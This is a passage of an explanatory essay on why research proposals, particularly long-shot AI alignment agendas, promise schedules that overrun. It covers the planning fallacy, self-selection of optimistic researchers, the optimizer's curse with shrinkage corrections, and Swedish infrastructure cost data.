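# Optimistic and Misleading Schedules in Research Proposals, and What AI Safety Funders Can Do About Them

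## Why the schedule in a proposal matters for long-shot alignment research

AI alignment research is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems act on the intentions of the people who build and use them. The best-known current method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the highly rated ones. It works only as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI argued that people will not be able to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, and that current methods will therefore fail on such systems.

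Much alignment research is about AI that does not exist yet. Some of it still moves in small steps, with researchers finding a fault in a current model, trying a fix and publishing within the year. A long-shot agenda (or moonshot) is a research programme with a small chance of a very large payoff, and it usually needs years of work before anyone can use any part of it. Researchers working on provable safety guarantees, for example, seek a mathematical proof that an AI system will stay within certain limits, given a formal model of the world in which it acts. Whole-brain emulation would copy a human brain into software in enough detail for the copy to think as the person did, in the hope that it would keep human values. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit headed by Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of learning from human feedback, may belong here too. The introduction to his lectures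 in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) describes the centre's work as a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely.

Long-shot alignment research needs money long before it has results, and researchers often get that money by writing a proposal. The proposal usually gives a time to completion, called the stated schedule, and any time the project takes beyond that is the overrun.

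### From call to award

A grant competition starts with a call, in which a funder announces a subject, a budget and a deadline. Researchers reply with proposals that set out the question, the method, the people, the cost and the timetable. Reviewers, often researchers from neighbouring fields, score the proposals, and the funder pays for the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out.

A funder's selection rate, the share of applications it accepts, can be low. A draft of *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) puts it at around 10 per cent for the Advanced Grants of the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research. The paper also cites a survey in which astronomers spent 116 hours, on average, writing one application. The two figures come from different competitions, but together they suggest that an applicant may spend about three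 working weeks on a proposal that will probably fail. Applicants therefore need every part of the proposal, including the timetable, to improve its chances.

A funder has less control over a project after awarding the grant. Carnehl and colleagues describe grants as advance payments without contractually enforceable goals, because nobody can specify beforehand what open-ended research will find. A prize, by contrast, pays only for a finished result. A grant funder can monitor the work, stop the grant early, or count a poor record against the researchers when they next apply, but it cannot enforce a deadline for a theorem as a city can for a bridge.

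Economists divide the funder's problem into hidden information (applicants know things about their project that the funder does not) and hidden action (the funder cannot see or control how grantees use the money). Both affect schedules. Before the award, applicants usually know better than reviewers how long each step is likely to take. Afterwards, if a project is two years behind, the funder can't easily tell whether the problem was harder than anyone expected, the schedule was too optimistic, or the team spent its time on something else. Reviewers have even less evidence for judging a long shot's schedule, since there may be no finished project of the same kind to compare it with.

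Researchers have long promised future results to patrons. Carnehl and colleagues describe how Galileo, negotiating for a post with the Grand Duke of Tuscany in 1610, offered him inventions that no other prince could match and said he was "certain" he could find more.

### What a late method is worth

A safety method needs to be ready before companies release the AI systems it is meant for. If it is late, they release those systems without it, and the harm it was supposed to prevent may be impossible to undo. By contrast, a late result in most fields keeps nearly all its value. If an astronomer measures the mass of a star two years behind schedule, other astronomers lose only two years' use of the number.

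Suppose a method has a 60 per cent chance of arriving in time if its developers finish after four years, and a 40 per cent chance if they finish after six. The applicants promise four years and take six. If q is the chance that the research succeeds at all and V is the value of the method if it arrives in time, the funder thought the project had an expected value of q × 0.6 × V, but it was q × 0.4 × V, a third less. Because q appears in both expressions, the proportional loss is the same for a fairly safe project as for one with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success.

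The share of the value that an overrun destroys is the chance that the AI systems in question arrive during the overrun, given that they had not arrived before it began. In 60 of every 100 possible futures, the systems have not arrived by the end of year four, and in 20 of those 60, they arrive during the next two years, which gives the loss of one third.

This assumes that a late method is worth nothing, but developers might still apply it to later systems. If a late method keeps a quarter of its value, the funder expected 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70 of V (leaving q aside) and got 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.55. The loss is then about 21 per cent, which is smaller but still large for one line in a proposal.

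An optimistic schedule can also lead a funder to pick the wrong team. Suppose a second team has an equally good idea, the same budget and an accurate estimate of five years, which gives it a 50 per cent chance of finishing in time. The funder compares this with the 60 per cent implied by the first team's four-year schedule and picks the first team, whose real chance is 40 per cent.

How fast the chance falls depends on when one expects advanced AI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). They range from 2027, in the investor Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report, to a median of 2050 among the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Part of the gap comes from definitions. Benaich's report doesn't define AGI, while the panel's definition requires AI to outperform the top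 tenth of professionals at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost.

A funder who accepts the 2050 median might put the two chances in the example at 95 and 92 per cent, and the same two-year overrun would then reduce the project's value by about 3 per cent. Others expect AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. A funder who agrees with him might put the chances at 20 and 10 per cent, and the overrun would then halve the project's value. (These pairs are invented, like the first.) But on this view a four-year project would probably finish too late even on schedule, and the money might do more good in shorter work.

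Forecasts also change while the research is under way. Within about three months, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for one AI milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The milestone is AI so good at coding that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than do without it. On that forecast, a team that had kept exactly to its plan would still have lost about a year and a half of its margin.

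OpenAI set a well-known schedule in July 2023, when it created a team called Superalignment and gave itself four years to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment", while conceding that success was not guaranteed. By May 2024 it had disbanded the team of about 25 people, amid resignations and complaints that it had withheld computing power it had promised them, as Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI said its other research teams were absorbing the work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). The team's end is no evidence that four years was too short, because the team lost its leaders and resources long before the July 2027 deadline. The schedule also differs from one in a grant proposal because OpenAI was addressing the public and possible recruits, not a grant panel.

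### The planning fallacy

Researchers can propose schedules that are too short without lying. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to stay confident that their own project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects ran late.

In the classic experiment, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada, all in the last semester of an honours thesis course. They asked each student for three forecasts of when the thesis would be ready: one as accurate as possible, one assuming that everything went as well as it possibly could, and one assuming that everything went as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator then recorded the day each thesis came in. Buehler and colleagues chose this task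 as a hard test because the thesis mattered to the students, who were close to finishing it.

| Forecast | Average prediction | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students actually took 55.5 days on average. Fewer than a third met their own best guess, and more than half missed even the date they had given for the case in which everything went wrong. The average leaves out four students who had still not handed in a thesis two semesters later, so the real gap between prediction and outcome was wider. Still, students who predicted a longer time tended to take longer (the correlation between best guess and outcome was 0.77), so the predictions put them in roughly the right order.

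According to Buehler and colleagues, people make this error because they forecast by imagining the steps of the task in front of them following one another. They seldom ask how long similar tasks took before, and when they do remember a delay, they tend to blame it on something that won't happen again. One of the paper's examples is an academic who blames an unfinished weekend's work on a visit from the in-laws, and who expects to finish everything this weekend because the in-laws are away. In a later experiment in the same paper, the bias disappeared when the experimenters had students connect their past experience with the forecast. In another, people who predicted someone else's completion time overestimated it.

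*Backward planning*, a paper on ways to reduce this underestimation, reports that later studies have found it in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. It is harder to say how much of this applies to a proposal for alignment research. The thesis students had nothing to gain by naming an early date, so their optimism was presumably sincere, and competition for money could only add to it. But a thesis is one person's work over a few months, of a type that thousands of students have finished, while a long-shot agenda occupies a team for years and may have no finished predecessor. The students took 64 per cent longer than their best guess. At that ratio, a promised four years would become about six and a half, which is close to the invented example, but 37 undergraduates are no basis for that calculation. The experiment does support expecting people to finish late even when their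 estimates are sincere.

The proposals that funders see, and the ones they choose, might be more optimistic than researchers' plans in general. One possible reason is self-selection, since the people most hopeful about an unlikely idea are the ones who decide to spend years on it. Another is the optimizer's curse, which would operate even if applicants had no bias, because estimates contain honest errors and a funder who picks the most attractive proposals picks many that look good partly because of those errors. A less charitable explanation is strategic misrepresentation, in which applicants try to win funding by proposing a shorter schedule than they privately expect. Some hold that short schedules do little harm whatever their cause, since funders can discount them and hard projects might never start without some optimism.

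## Why the leaders of long shots tend to be optimists

A researcher who leads a long-shot agenda has usually chosen it over several others. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, the economist Eric Van den Steen (2004) argued that this choice alone tends to make people optimists, even if they are honest and reason correctly from what they believe.

### Choosing the agenda that looks best

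In Van den Steen's model, people choose among several actions and hold different beliefs about how likely each one is to succeed. These beliefs are priors, which people hold before they see any evidence, so two people can disagree without either having made a mistake. Each person picks the action they think is most likely to succeed. Because overrating an action makes a person more likely to pick it, people overrate the actions they pick more often than they underrate them.

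Suppose Ada gives formal safety proofs an 18 per cent chance of working and whole-brain emulation 7 per cent, while Ben gives them 6 and 17. Ada goes to work on proofs and Ben on emulation. Their average estimate for each agenda is 12 per cent, but the person working on it estimates 17 or 18. Each also thinks the other is working on the less promising agenda. Santos-Pinto and Sobel (2005) note in *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments* that the same is true throughout Van den Steen's basic model, where all the agents consider their own choice at least as good as anyone else's and believe that the others overestimate their chances.

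Suppose ten agendas each have a 10 per cent chance of success. A researcher's estimates of those chances are right on average, but vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The agenda that looks best to her will therefore seem to have a chance of 10 + 1.54 × 5, or about 18 per cent. Her ten estimates still average 10 per cent, but she will spend years on the agenda that looks best, which is probably the one she has overrated most.

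*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the gap at about 0.85 standard deviations for a choice among three equal options and about two for a choice among thirty. The table applies the same arithmetic to the research example, with a true chance of 10 per cent in every cell.

| Agendas compared | Scatter of 2.5 points | Scatter of 5 points | Scatter of 7.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.1% | 14.2% | 16.3% |
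| 10 | 13.8% | 17.7% | 21.5% |
| 30 | 15.1% | 20.2% | 25.3% |

Van den Steen reached the same result for his own model, in which optimism grows with the number of projects and with the spread of people's beliefs. Both are probably large in a young field, because researchers keep proposing new agendas and have few finished ones to check their judgement against.

The gap shrinks if some agendas are better than others. With two equal agendas and a scatter of 5 points, the researcher overrates her choice by 2.8 points on average. If one agenda's true chance is 10 points higher, she usually picks it because it is better, and she overrates her choice by only about 1 point on average.

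Selection also happens among people. Suppose a hundred researchers consider one unpopular agenda, again with a true chance of success of 10 per cent and a scatter of 5 points in their estimates, and only the most hopeful of them takes it up. On average, that person will estimate the chance at about 22 or 23 per cent.

A researcher who knew that every agenda had the same chance of success and that her estimates were noisy would cut her estimate from 18 per cent to 10. Van den Steen's agents don't make this correction because each treats their own belief as the right starting point and so sees no noise to remove. His claim that optimists can be rational depends on this assumption, which some economists would reject. If researchers instead accept that their estimates are noisy, whether they correct for the noise is an empirical question.

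### Whether people allow for their own errors

*Good Choice, Bad Judgment* (Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, 2018) tested this in four studies with students and managers, who estimated the sale prices of houses, the scores of job candidates or the amount of money in jars. People who judged the options one at a time were generally unbiased, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, but those who saw several together significantly overestimated the most valuable one.

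In one of the house experiments in Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, participants looked at listing sheets from recent sales, chose the house they thought had sold for the most, and then estimated its price. They overestimated the price by significantly more than people did when estimating the price of a single house assigned at random. A wish to justify their choice cannot fully explain this, because in a later experiment participants overestimated the houses they would go on to choose even before they had made the choice.

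As the arithmetic predicts, the overestimates were larger when the true values were close together, when participants were less certain of them and when there were more options. They persisted even when participants had information that directly signalled each option's value. Feiler advises managers to pick the option that looks best and then lower their expectations of it.

These tasks took minutes, and the participants had no specialist knowledge. Alignment researchers spend far longer on the decision, and colleagues criticise their reasons, which could remove some errors. But anyone could look up the correct answers in the experiments, whereas nobody knows an alignment agenda's true chance of success.

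### Learning from past projects

Researchers might correct their estimates by looking at how similar ideas turned out. *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (Jehiel, 2018) shows how this can itself cause optimism, because the record contains only projects that somebody started, whether they succeeded or failed. Each investor in the model forms an impression of a project, looks up past projects that make the same impression, and invests if those returned more than they cost on average.

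Suppose, to put invented figures on Jehiel's illustration, that half of all possible businesses earn 100, half earn nothing, and each costs 60 to open. A business that earns 100 is equally likely to make a good or a medium impression on an investor, and one that earns nothing is equally likely to make a bad or a medium impression. Investors form their impressions independently. A business that makes a medium impression is equally likely to earn 100 or nothing, so it earns 50 on average, which is less than it costs to open. Investors who know these odds therefore open a business only if their impression is good.

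A newcomer who doesn't know the odds then studies the businesses these investors opened. All of them are lucrative, and half make a medium impression on him. He concludes that businesses that make a medium impression on him are reliably lucrative, so he opens one.

If everyone learns this way, investors also open some poor businesses, which makes the record less flattering but removes only part of the error. Two-thirds of the open businesses that make a medium impression on an investor are now lucrative, so he expects a return of 67, pays 60 and receives an average of 50.

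Jehiel found that the bias disappears if all investors form the same impression of a given project, and that it can reverse if better impressions do not reliably go with better returns. He also found that investors who know the odds increase the bias in everyone else. They start only the most promising projects, so people who judge by their record become too optimistic about projects that make only a middling impression.

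Alignment researchers have few finished long shots of their own to study, but they may look to the histories of older fields. If they compare a new idea with the early ideas behind famous research programmes, they see only ideas that somebody thought worth starting. Failed programmes probably also leave fewer records than successful ones, and Jehiel expects these missing failures to make people even more optimistic.

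Researchers can also learn from their own failures, but one failed long shot tells them little about its true odds. Suppose an observer thinks an agenda is equally likely to have the 18 per cent chance of success per attempt that its leader claims or a 10 per cent chance. An attempt would fail with a probability of 82 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second, so after one failure the observer should give the lower figure a probability of 52 per cent. Ten failures in a row would raise that only to 72 per cent. The agents in Van den Steen's model attribute failure to outside factors and success to their own choice of action, so the leader may learn even less.

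*Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine, 2018) models people who learn about their own ability and work harder when they are more confident. If they believe that effort reliably improves results, they lose overconfidence faster than underconfidence and end up underconfident on average. If they believe that more effort makes their results depend more on luck, they end up overconfident. A long-shot agenda seems closer to the second case, since years of extra work mostly increase how much its leaders have staked on an uncertain idea, but this is a guess about how they think.

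Better feedback might not cure the optimism either. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who competed repeatedly in a high-stakes tournament and learned their ranking each time. Measured against a statistical forecast from their past results, 48 per cent of the managers were overconfident in their predictions and 21 per cent were underconfident. The average prediction was too high by half a quintile, or about ten places in a hundred. Experienced managers were about as overconfident as the rest, and managers who made overconfident predictions tended to remember their past results as better than they were. If people misremember the feedback they get, a young field's lack of feedback may matter less than the arithmetic implies.

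### Founders and inventors

People who start companies also take on projects with a small chance of a large payoff. Companies with venture capital are the most similar to research long shots. The review *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014) describes a sample of about 22,000 companies with venture capital. The founders' shares ended up worthless in almost three-quarters of them, but a few enormous successes raised the average value to $5.8 million.

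The best-known evidence of optimism among founders is a survey of about 3,000 entrepreneurs by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988). As Åstebro and colleagues report, 33 per cent of them put their own odds of success at 10 out of 10, although they gave much lower odds to similar businesses. Half of the US companies that started between 1976 and 2001 closed within four years, and 70 per cent within ten. The survey cannot distinguish people who overrate their own ability from people who expect good luck in general. The respondents had also already started their businesses, and they faced no penalty for inaccurate answers.

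Camerer and Lovallo (1999) avoided the last problem by using real money. Undergraduates and business students could enter a market in which their payoff depended on their rank among the entrants. The experimenters assigned ranks at random in one condition and by performance in a trivia quiz in the other. Significantly more people entered when rank depended on skill, even though they correctly predicted that too many would enter. Camerer and Lovallo concluded that each entrant expected to be among the most skilled. They also described "reference group neglect", in which people forget that their rivals chose to enter because they too thought they were good at quizzes. A researcher who compares herself with the average scientist, when her competitors for a grant all chose to apply and have strong ideas, would make the same mistake.

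Independent inventors are perhaps a closer match, since they work on their own ideas with little supervision. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) compared 820 Canadians who had paid a centre to assess their inventions with 300 members of the general public. Of the inventors the centre advised to stop, 29 per cent kept spending money on their inventions and 51 per cent kept spending time. Follow-up data showed that these further efforts produced little or nothing of value.

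The inventors were both more optimistic and more overconfident than the public. Åstebro and his co-authors measured overconfidence by comparing people's predicted and actual scores on a general knowledge test, and found that it had no effect on whether inventors persisted. Optimism, a general expectation that good things will happen, had a large effect. After being advised to stop, optimists spent 166 per cent more than pessimists. Past spending also mattered, and an inventor who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. Adomdza's *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?* also found an effect from the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence outcomes that depend on chance.

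These results support self-selection, but through a different mechanism from Van den Steen's. His agents tend to choose an action that they overrate, and need not be hopeful about anything else, whereas the inventors who persisted were optimists in general. Other studies also support self-selection. One compared people's guesses about their own life expectancy with actuarial tables and found that the more optimistic were more likely to be entrepreneurs. Another, by Dawson and colleagues, measured British people's optimism about their pay while they were still employees, and found that the optimists later earned less in business than the pessimists did. Because these people were optimistic before they started a business, choosing the business cannot have caused that optimism.

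About 70 per cent of the inventors did stop spending money when a knowledgeable outsider told them to. A grant pays for alignment researchers' work, so they lose less money by continuing and may have less reason to stop. They also rarely have an outside assessor as reliable as the Waterloo centre, which had a record of judging inventions.

### When confidence is reasonable

Some apparent overconfidence may be sound reasoning. Several economists, including Benoît and Dubra (2011), whom Åstebro and colleagues cite, have argued that people can rationally place themselves above average, even when most people do so.

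Suppose half the researchers in a field are highly able and always succeed in a small pilot study, while the other half succeed half the time. Out of 100 researchers, 75 will succeed, and 50 of those are highly able. Each of the 75 can correctly conclude that they have a two-thirds chance of being in the better half, so a survey would find three-quarters of the field believing that they are probably better than most. Researchers who know little about their rivals may also have good grounds to rank themselves higher.

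Benoît and Dubra's argument applies to rankings, so it counts most against studies like Camerer and Lovallo's, which test whether people think they will beat others. It is a much weaker defence of someone who overrates their absolute chance of success. If 1,000 entrepreneurs each say they are certain to succeed, they are well calibrated only if practically all of them do, and the closure rates make that unlikely. In the ten-agenda example, the researcher's 18 per cent is too high.

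Santos-Pinto and Sobel offer another reason why people rank themselves highly. People disagree about which skills matter, and they train in the ones they think important. One driver practises parking, another practises merging into fast traffic, and each judges the other by the skill they practised. Similarly, a mathematician who thinks alignment needs proofs will get better at proofs and may conclude that she is the best person to lead the work. If she and the other candidates disagree only about which skills matter, she may be right by her own standard.

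### Other reasons to lead a long shot

Someone may also lead a long shot without overrating it. They might like risk, although the evidence for this among founders is mixed. Norwegians who held more of their wealth in shares were more likely to start companies, but when Holm, Opper and Nee (2013) offered real-money gambles to 700 Chinese entrepreneurs and 200 other people, they found no difference in taste for risk. The same entrepreneurs were more willing than the others to enter contests of skill, though on average they did not overestimate how they would rank. They may have entered because they enjoyed competing.

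Others value independence. Åstebro and colleagues describe an experiment in which students gave up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings to have their payoff depend on their own answer to a question rather than a partner's. By one estimate, Americans who had been self-employed for ten years had median earnings 35 per cent below what they could have had as employees. A researcher might make a similar sacrifice to work on a problem she chose herself. Another might choose a long shot because she gives up little by doing so. A specialist in formal proofs, for example, may have few other ways to contribute to AI safety.

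A researcher who gives an agenda a 1 per cent chance of success may still think it the best use of her time if the payoff would be large enough and few others are trying. Some leaders also know more than their critics. An agenda's founder may have spent years on details that a reviewer has read about only briefly. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that entrepreneurs earn their returns partly through skill in seeing opportunities that others miss.

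Leading a long shot is weak evidence of optimism by itself. Optimism is more likely when leaders give their agenda a higher chance of success than equally well-informed colleagues do, and when they chose it mainly because they expected it to work.

### From chances to dates

A researcher can be too hopeful about whether an idea will work and still be realistic about how long it will take. If she chooses among agendas only by her estimate of their chance of success, and her errors in those estimates are unrelated to her errors about time, her choice won't bias her schedule.

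Most alignment researchers probably care about speed as well, because a method that arrives late may be worth much less. Suppose ten agendas each need eight years, and a researcher's estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. If she picks the agenda that looks quickest, she will expect to finish in about 4.9 years. If she weighs speed and chance of success equally, she will expect to take about 5.8 years, and her estimate of the chance of success falls to about 15 per cent, because the selection effect is now split between the two kinds of error. On this reasoning, the more urgent researchers believe their work to be, the more optimistic about dates their choices will make them.

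General optimism could also affect schedules directly, since a person who expects good things to happen will presumably expect few delays. But the studies of founders and inventors covered success, sales, earnings and spending, not schedules, so they cannot show how large this effect is. The thesis students in Buehler and colleagues' experiment underestimated how long an ordinary piece of coursework would take them, which suggests that people are somewhat optimistic about dates even before self-selection adds to that optimism.

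Alignment researchers could test this by estimating the chance of success and finishing date of their own agenda and of everyone else's. If self-selection matters, the people working on an agenda will give it a better chance than other researchers do, and if it affects schedules, they will also expect to finish sooner. The comparison would not show who was right, since insiders may know more, but researchers could check predicted dates for early milestones within a year or two.

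## Why the best-looking proposals overrun even when the estimates are honest

Self-selection acts on researchers before they write a proposal, and the funder then chooses among the proposals. If it favours short schedules, the projects it picks will tend to overrun because of the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the curse in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that it occurs even if each estimate is unbiased.

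Let A be the proposal with the shortest stated schedule, and B the project that would actually finish first. A's stated schedule is no longer than B's, but A takes at least as long to finish, so A's overrun is at least as large as B's. B's overrun averages zero because we chose B by its true duration, not its estimated one. A's overrun therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if the funder might pick the wrong project. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the same proof for estimates of value, where the highest estimate wins.

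In the simplest model with normal errors, all n projects take the same time μ, and each estimate has an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If F(t) is the chance that one estimate is t or less, the chance that the shortest of the n estimates is longer than t is (1 − F(t))ⁿ. The shortest estimate then averages μ − dσ, where d depends only on n. The value of d was 1.54 for the researcher choosing among ten agendas, and it is 1.87 for twenty proposals. Because every project takes μ, the project with the shortest estimate overruns by dσ on average.

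### Twenty proposals

If projects differ in length, a short estimate is usually short partly because the project is shorter than average and partly because the estimate is too low. Suppose twenty proposals have true durations that average 8 years with a standard deviation of 1.5, and each estimate has an unbiased error with the same standard deviation. The variances add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.12 years. The shortest of the twenty estimates will average 8 − 1.87 × 2.12, or about 4.0 years.

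Half the variance in the stated schedules comes from real differences between projects and half from error. If a proposal promises to finish in four years when the average is eight, the funder should therefore expect it to take about six. That is 50% longer than its team promised, even though all twenty applicants gave honest estimates.

In four out of five such competitions, at least one applicant will promise to finish in under five years, but only 37 per cent of all the competitions will include a project that can finish that quickly.

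The funder has still chosen well. A project picked at random would take 8 years, and a funder that knew every true duration would pick one that takes about 5.2 years. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is in the naive estimate of the payoff, not in the decision.

### The shrinkage formula

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before seeing it. In the normal model, this means moving the estimate part of the way towards the average of its class, which statisticians call shrinkage:

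adjusted estimate = α × stated estimate + (1 − α) × class average

α = 1 / (1 + (σ_error / σ_true)²)

σ_error is the standard deviation of the errors and σ_true is that of the true durations. In the example the two are equal, so α is 0.5 and the 4.0 years become 0.5 × 4.0 + 0.5 × 8, or 6.0. If a funder adjusts every proposal this way, with the right figures, the one it picks will on average have no overrun. But Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those figures.

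Shrinkage changes the funder's expectations, but it can change the ranking only if some estimates are noisier than others. Say one team promises to finish in 5 years and its estimate has an error of 0.75 years, while another promises 4 years with an error of 3. With the same class average and true spread as before, α is 0.8 for the first estimate and 0.2 for the second. The funder should expect the first team to take 5.6 years and the second to take 7.2, even though the second promised to finish sooner.

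Long shots probably have the least accurate schedules, so a funder that ranks proposals at face value will tend to favour them because of errors in their estimates. The blogger titotal simulated a similar contest between charities in *The best cause will disappoint you*. Half the charities were speculative, with estimation errors four times as large as the rest, but the two halves were equally good on average. A speculative charity ranked first 93 per cent of the time and was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives. Alex Berger of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that supports AI safety work, commented on the post that he thought the problem affected his organisation too.

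The simulation assumes that the true quality of speculative charities varies no more than that of the others. If the true durations of long shots also vary more, which seems likely, α depends on the ratio of the two spreads, and the funder should shrink their estimates less.

### When the curse is small

The overrun is smaller when one project is clearly quicker than the others, as it is for a researcher with one clearly better agenda, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007 they corrected a simulation error that had made the overrun look too small. With estimation errors of 1.5 years and three projects that really take 6.5, 8 and 9.5 years, their corrected figures imply that the funder picks the quickest 73 per cent of the time and sees an average overrun of 0.8 years, compared with 0.3 years under the original figures.

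Shared errors also reduce the curse. If two projects will take equally long, and each estimate is independently a year too long or a year too short with even odds, the shorter estimate will be too short three times in four, and the average overrun will be half a year. But if both teams make the same mistake, choosing between them adds nothing to the expected overrun. Two teams working on safety proofs might share a guess about how quickly AI will learn to write proofs. A funder comparing their proposals would be less exposed to the curse from that guess than a funder comparing a proof project with a brain emulation project.

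### Eliasson and Fosgerau's model

*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) applies the same reasoning to roads and railways. In its model, each project has a true payoff X, which nobody sees until the project is built, and a forecast payoff Y, which is X plus noise. The decision maker tends to approve projects whose forecast exceeds a threshold c. Chance or politics can also affect the decision, as long as a better forecast makes approval more likely.

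They derive four propositions:

- Approved projects have a lower payoff on average than their forecasts.
- A higher threshold makes this gap larger.
- The gap is smaller for projects with a higher true payoff, if the noise simply adds to the payoff.
- Approved projects still have a higher payoff on average than projects chosen at random, and a higher threshold increases this advantage, provided that better projects tend to get better forecasts.

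A funder that raises its standard therefore gets better projects, but they overrun by more. The table shows this for a large pool of research proposals with the same spreads as the twenty above, where the funder accepts those with the shortest schedules.

| Share of proposals funded | Average stated schedule | Average true duration |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.0 years | 8.0 years |
| One in two | 6.3 years | 7.2 years |
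| One in three | 5.7 years | 6.8 years |
| One in ten | 4.3 years | 6.1 years |
| One in twenty | 3.6 years | 5.8 years |

The proposition about true payoffs has a counterpart for durations, which is that accepted projects overrun more on average the longer they really take. Suppose the funder accepts every proposal that promises to finish within five years. A project that really takes five years gets in unless its duration is overestimated, and will overrun by 1.2 years on average. One that really takes eight gets in only if its duration is underestimated by at least three years, and will overrun by 3.6 on average. Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest testing the model by looking for this pattern in finished projects. For research schedules the test would be weak, because dishonest applicants could produce the same pattern. If they all wrote "four years" whatever they believed, the longest projects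 would again overrun most.

Eliasson and Fosgerau assume only that forecasts are right on average across all projects, which is slightly too weak. Forecasts already shrunk correctly towards the class average meet that condition, yet the approved projects will show no average shortfall. Their result holds if the forecast is unbiased for each project separately, whatever its true payoff. Selection alone will therefore make honest applicants overrun only if they haven't already allowed for how long similar projects took. The planning fallacy experiments suggest that people seldom make that allowance.

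### Simulated Swedish projects

To see how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau used 461 road and rail projects that were candidates for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport investment plan. They treated each project's listed costs and benefits as the true ones and added random errors to make forecasts. They then selected the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs.

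With errors of 0.3 (a standard deviation of about 30 per cent), the selected projects' costs and benefits were on average about 15 per cent worse than forecast. With errors of 0.5, they were about 30 per cent worse. Another run made the competition harder by copying the list ten times and selecting one project in ten. With errors of 0.4, the forecasts in that run underestimated costs by almost 40 per cent and overestimated benefits by almost 30 per cent, and the bias grew quickly as fewer projects were selected. For comparison, average cost overruns in a summary of 21 studies ranged from zero to 50 per cent.

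The selected projects still had a much higher average ratio of benefits to costs than the whole list, even with large errors.

These are simulations of what selection could do, because Eliasson and Fosgerau had no data on how wrong the real forecasts were. They may understate the effect, because the listed figures were themselves estimates. The true costs and benefits probably varied less than those estimates did, and the bias is larger when projects are more alike.

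The mechanism also works only if the forecast influences the decision. Studies disagree on whether benefit-cost ratios affect which roads governments build, though Eliasson and Fosgerau think predicted costs almost always do. For research grants, the effect on schedules will be small if reviewers score the idea and barely look at the timetable.

### What happened to real Swedish projects

Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed 292 Swedish projects through the national plans of 2010 to 2022. Their estimated costs rose by almost 60 per cent on average from when the projects entered the plan to when they were ready for construction, but by only 7 per cent after the final go-ahead. In a partly overlapping set of 276 projects that finished between 2004 and 2022, final costs were on average 4 per cent above the estimate at the go-ahead.

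A minority of projects caused most of the cost increase during planning. Costs rose by 20 per cent or less in half of the projects, and the most common change was close to zero. Eliasson takes this as a sign that early estimates reflect a project's most likely cost, not its average cost.

Honest schedules could also be too short on average, even without competition. Consider a project with a 60 per cent chance of taking four years, a 25 per cent chance of six and a 15 per cent chance of ten. A researcher asked for the most likely duration would correctly say four years, but such projects take 5.4 years on average.

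According to Eliasson, the root cause is that the government in effect commits to projects too early. Projects must pass three decision points, but each revision of the plan usually drops fewer than a handful of projects, and often none. The government therefore selects projects on their earliest and least certain estimates. Once a project is safe from cancellation, its managers have less reason to look for savings, and landowners and municipalities can demand expensive additions in return for their cooperation. Early commitment also gives a project's supporters more reason to understate its cost at the start.

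Eliasson thinks selection alone can cause overruns, and says nobody knows whether optimism bias contributes much. He also thinks the Swedish Transport Administration, which prepares the estimates, has little incentive to understate them, though he is affiliated with the agency. His data can't isolate the effect of selection because they contain no outcomes for rejected projects and some of the increase came from deliberate design changes.

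The small overruns after the go-ahead fit the selection account, since few projects are dropped at that stage, but better information by then would explain them equally well. Awarding a research grant is more like entering a project into the plan than giving it the go-ahead, because the funder usually commits several years of money based on an early estimate and often never seriously considers stopping afterward.

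### What an average overrun can prove

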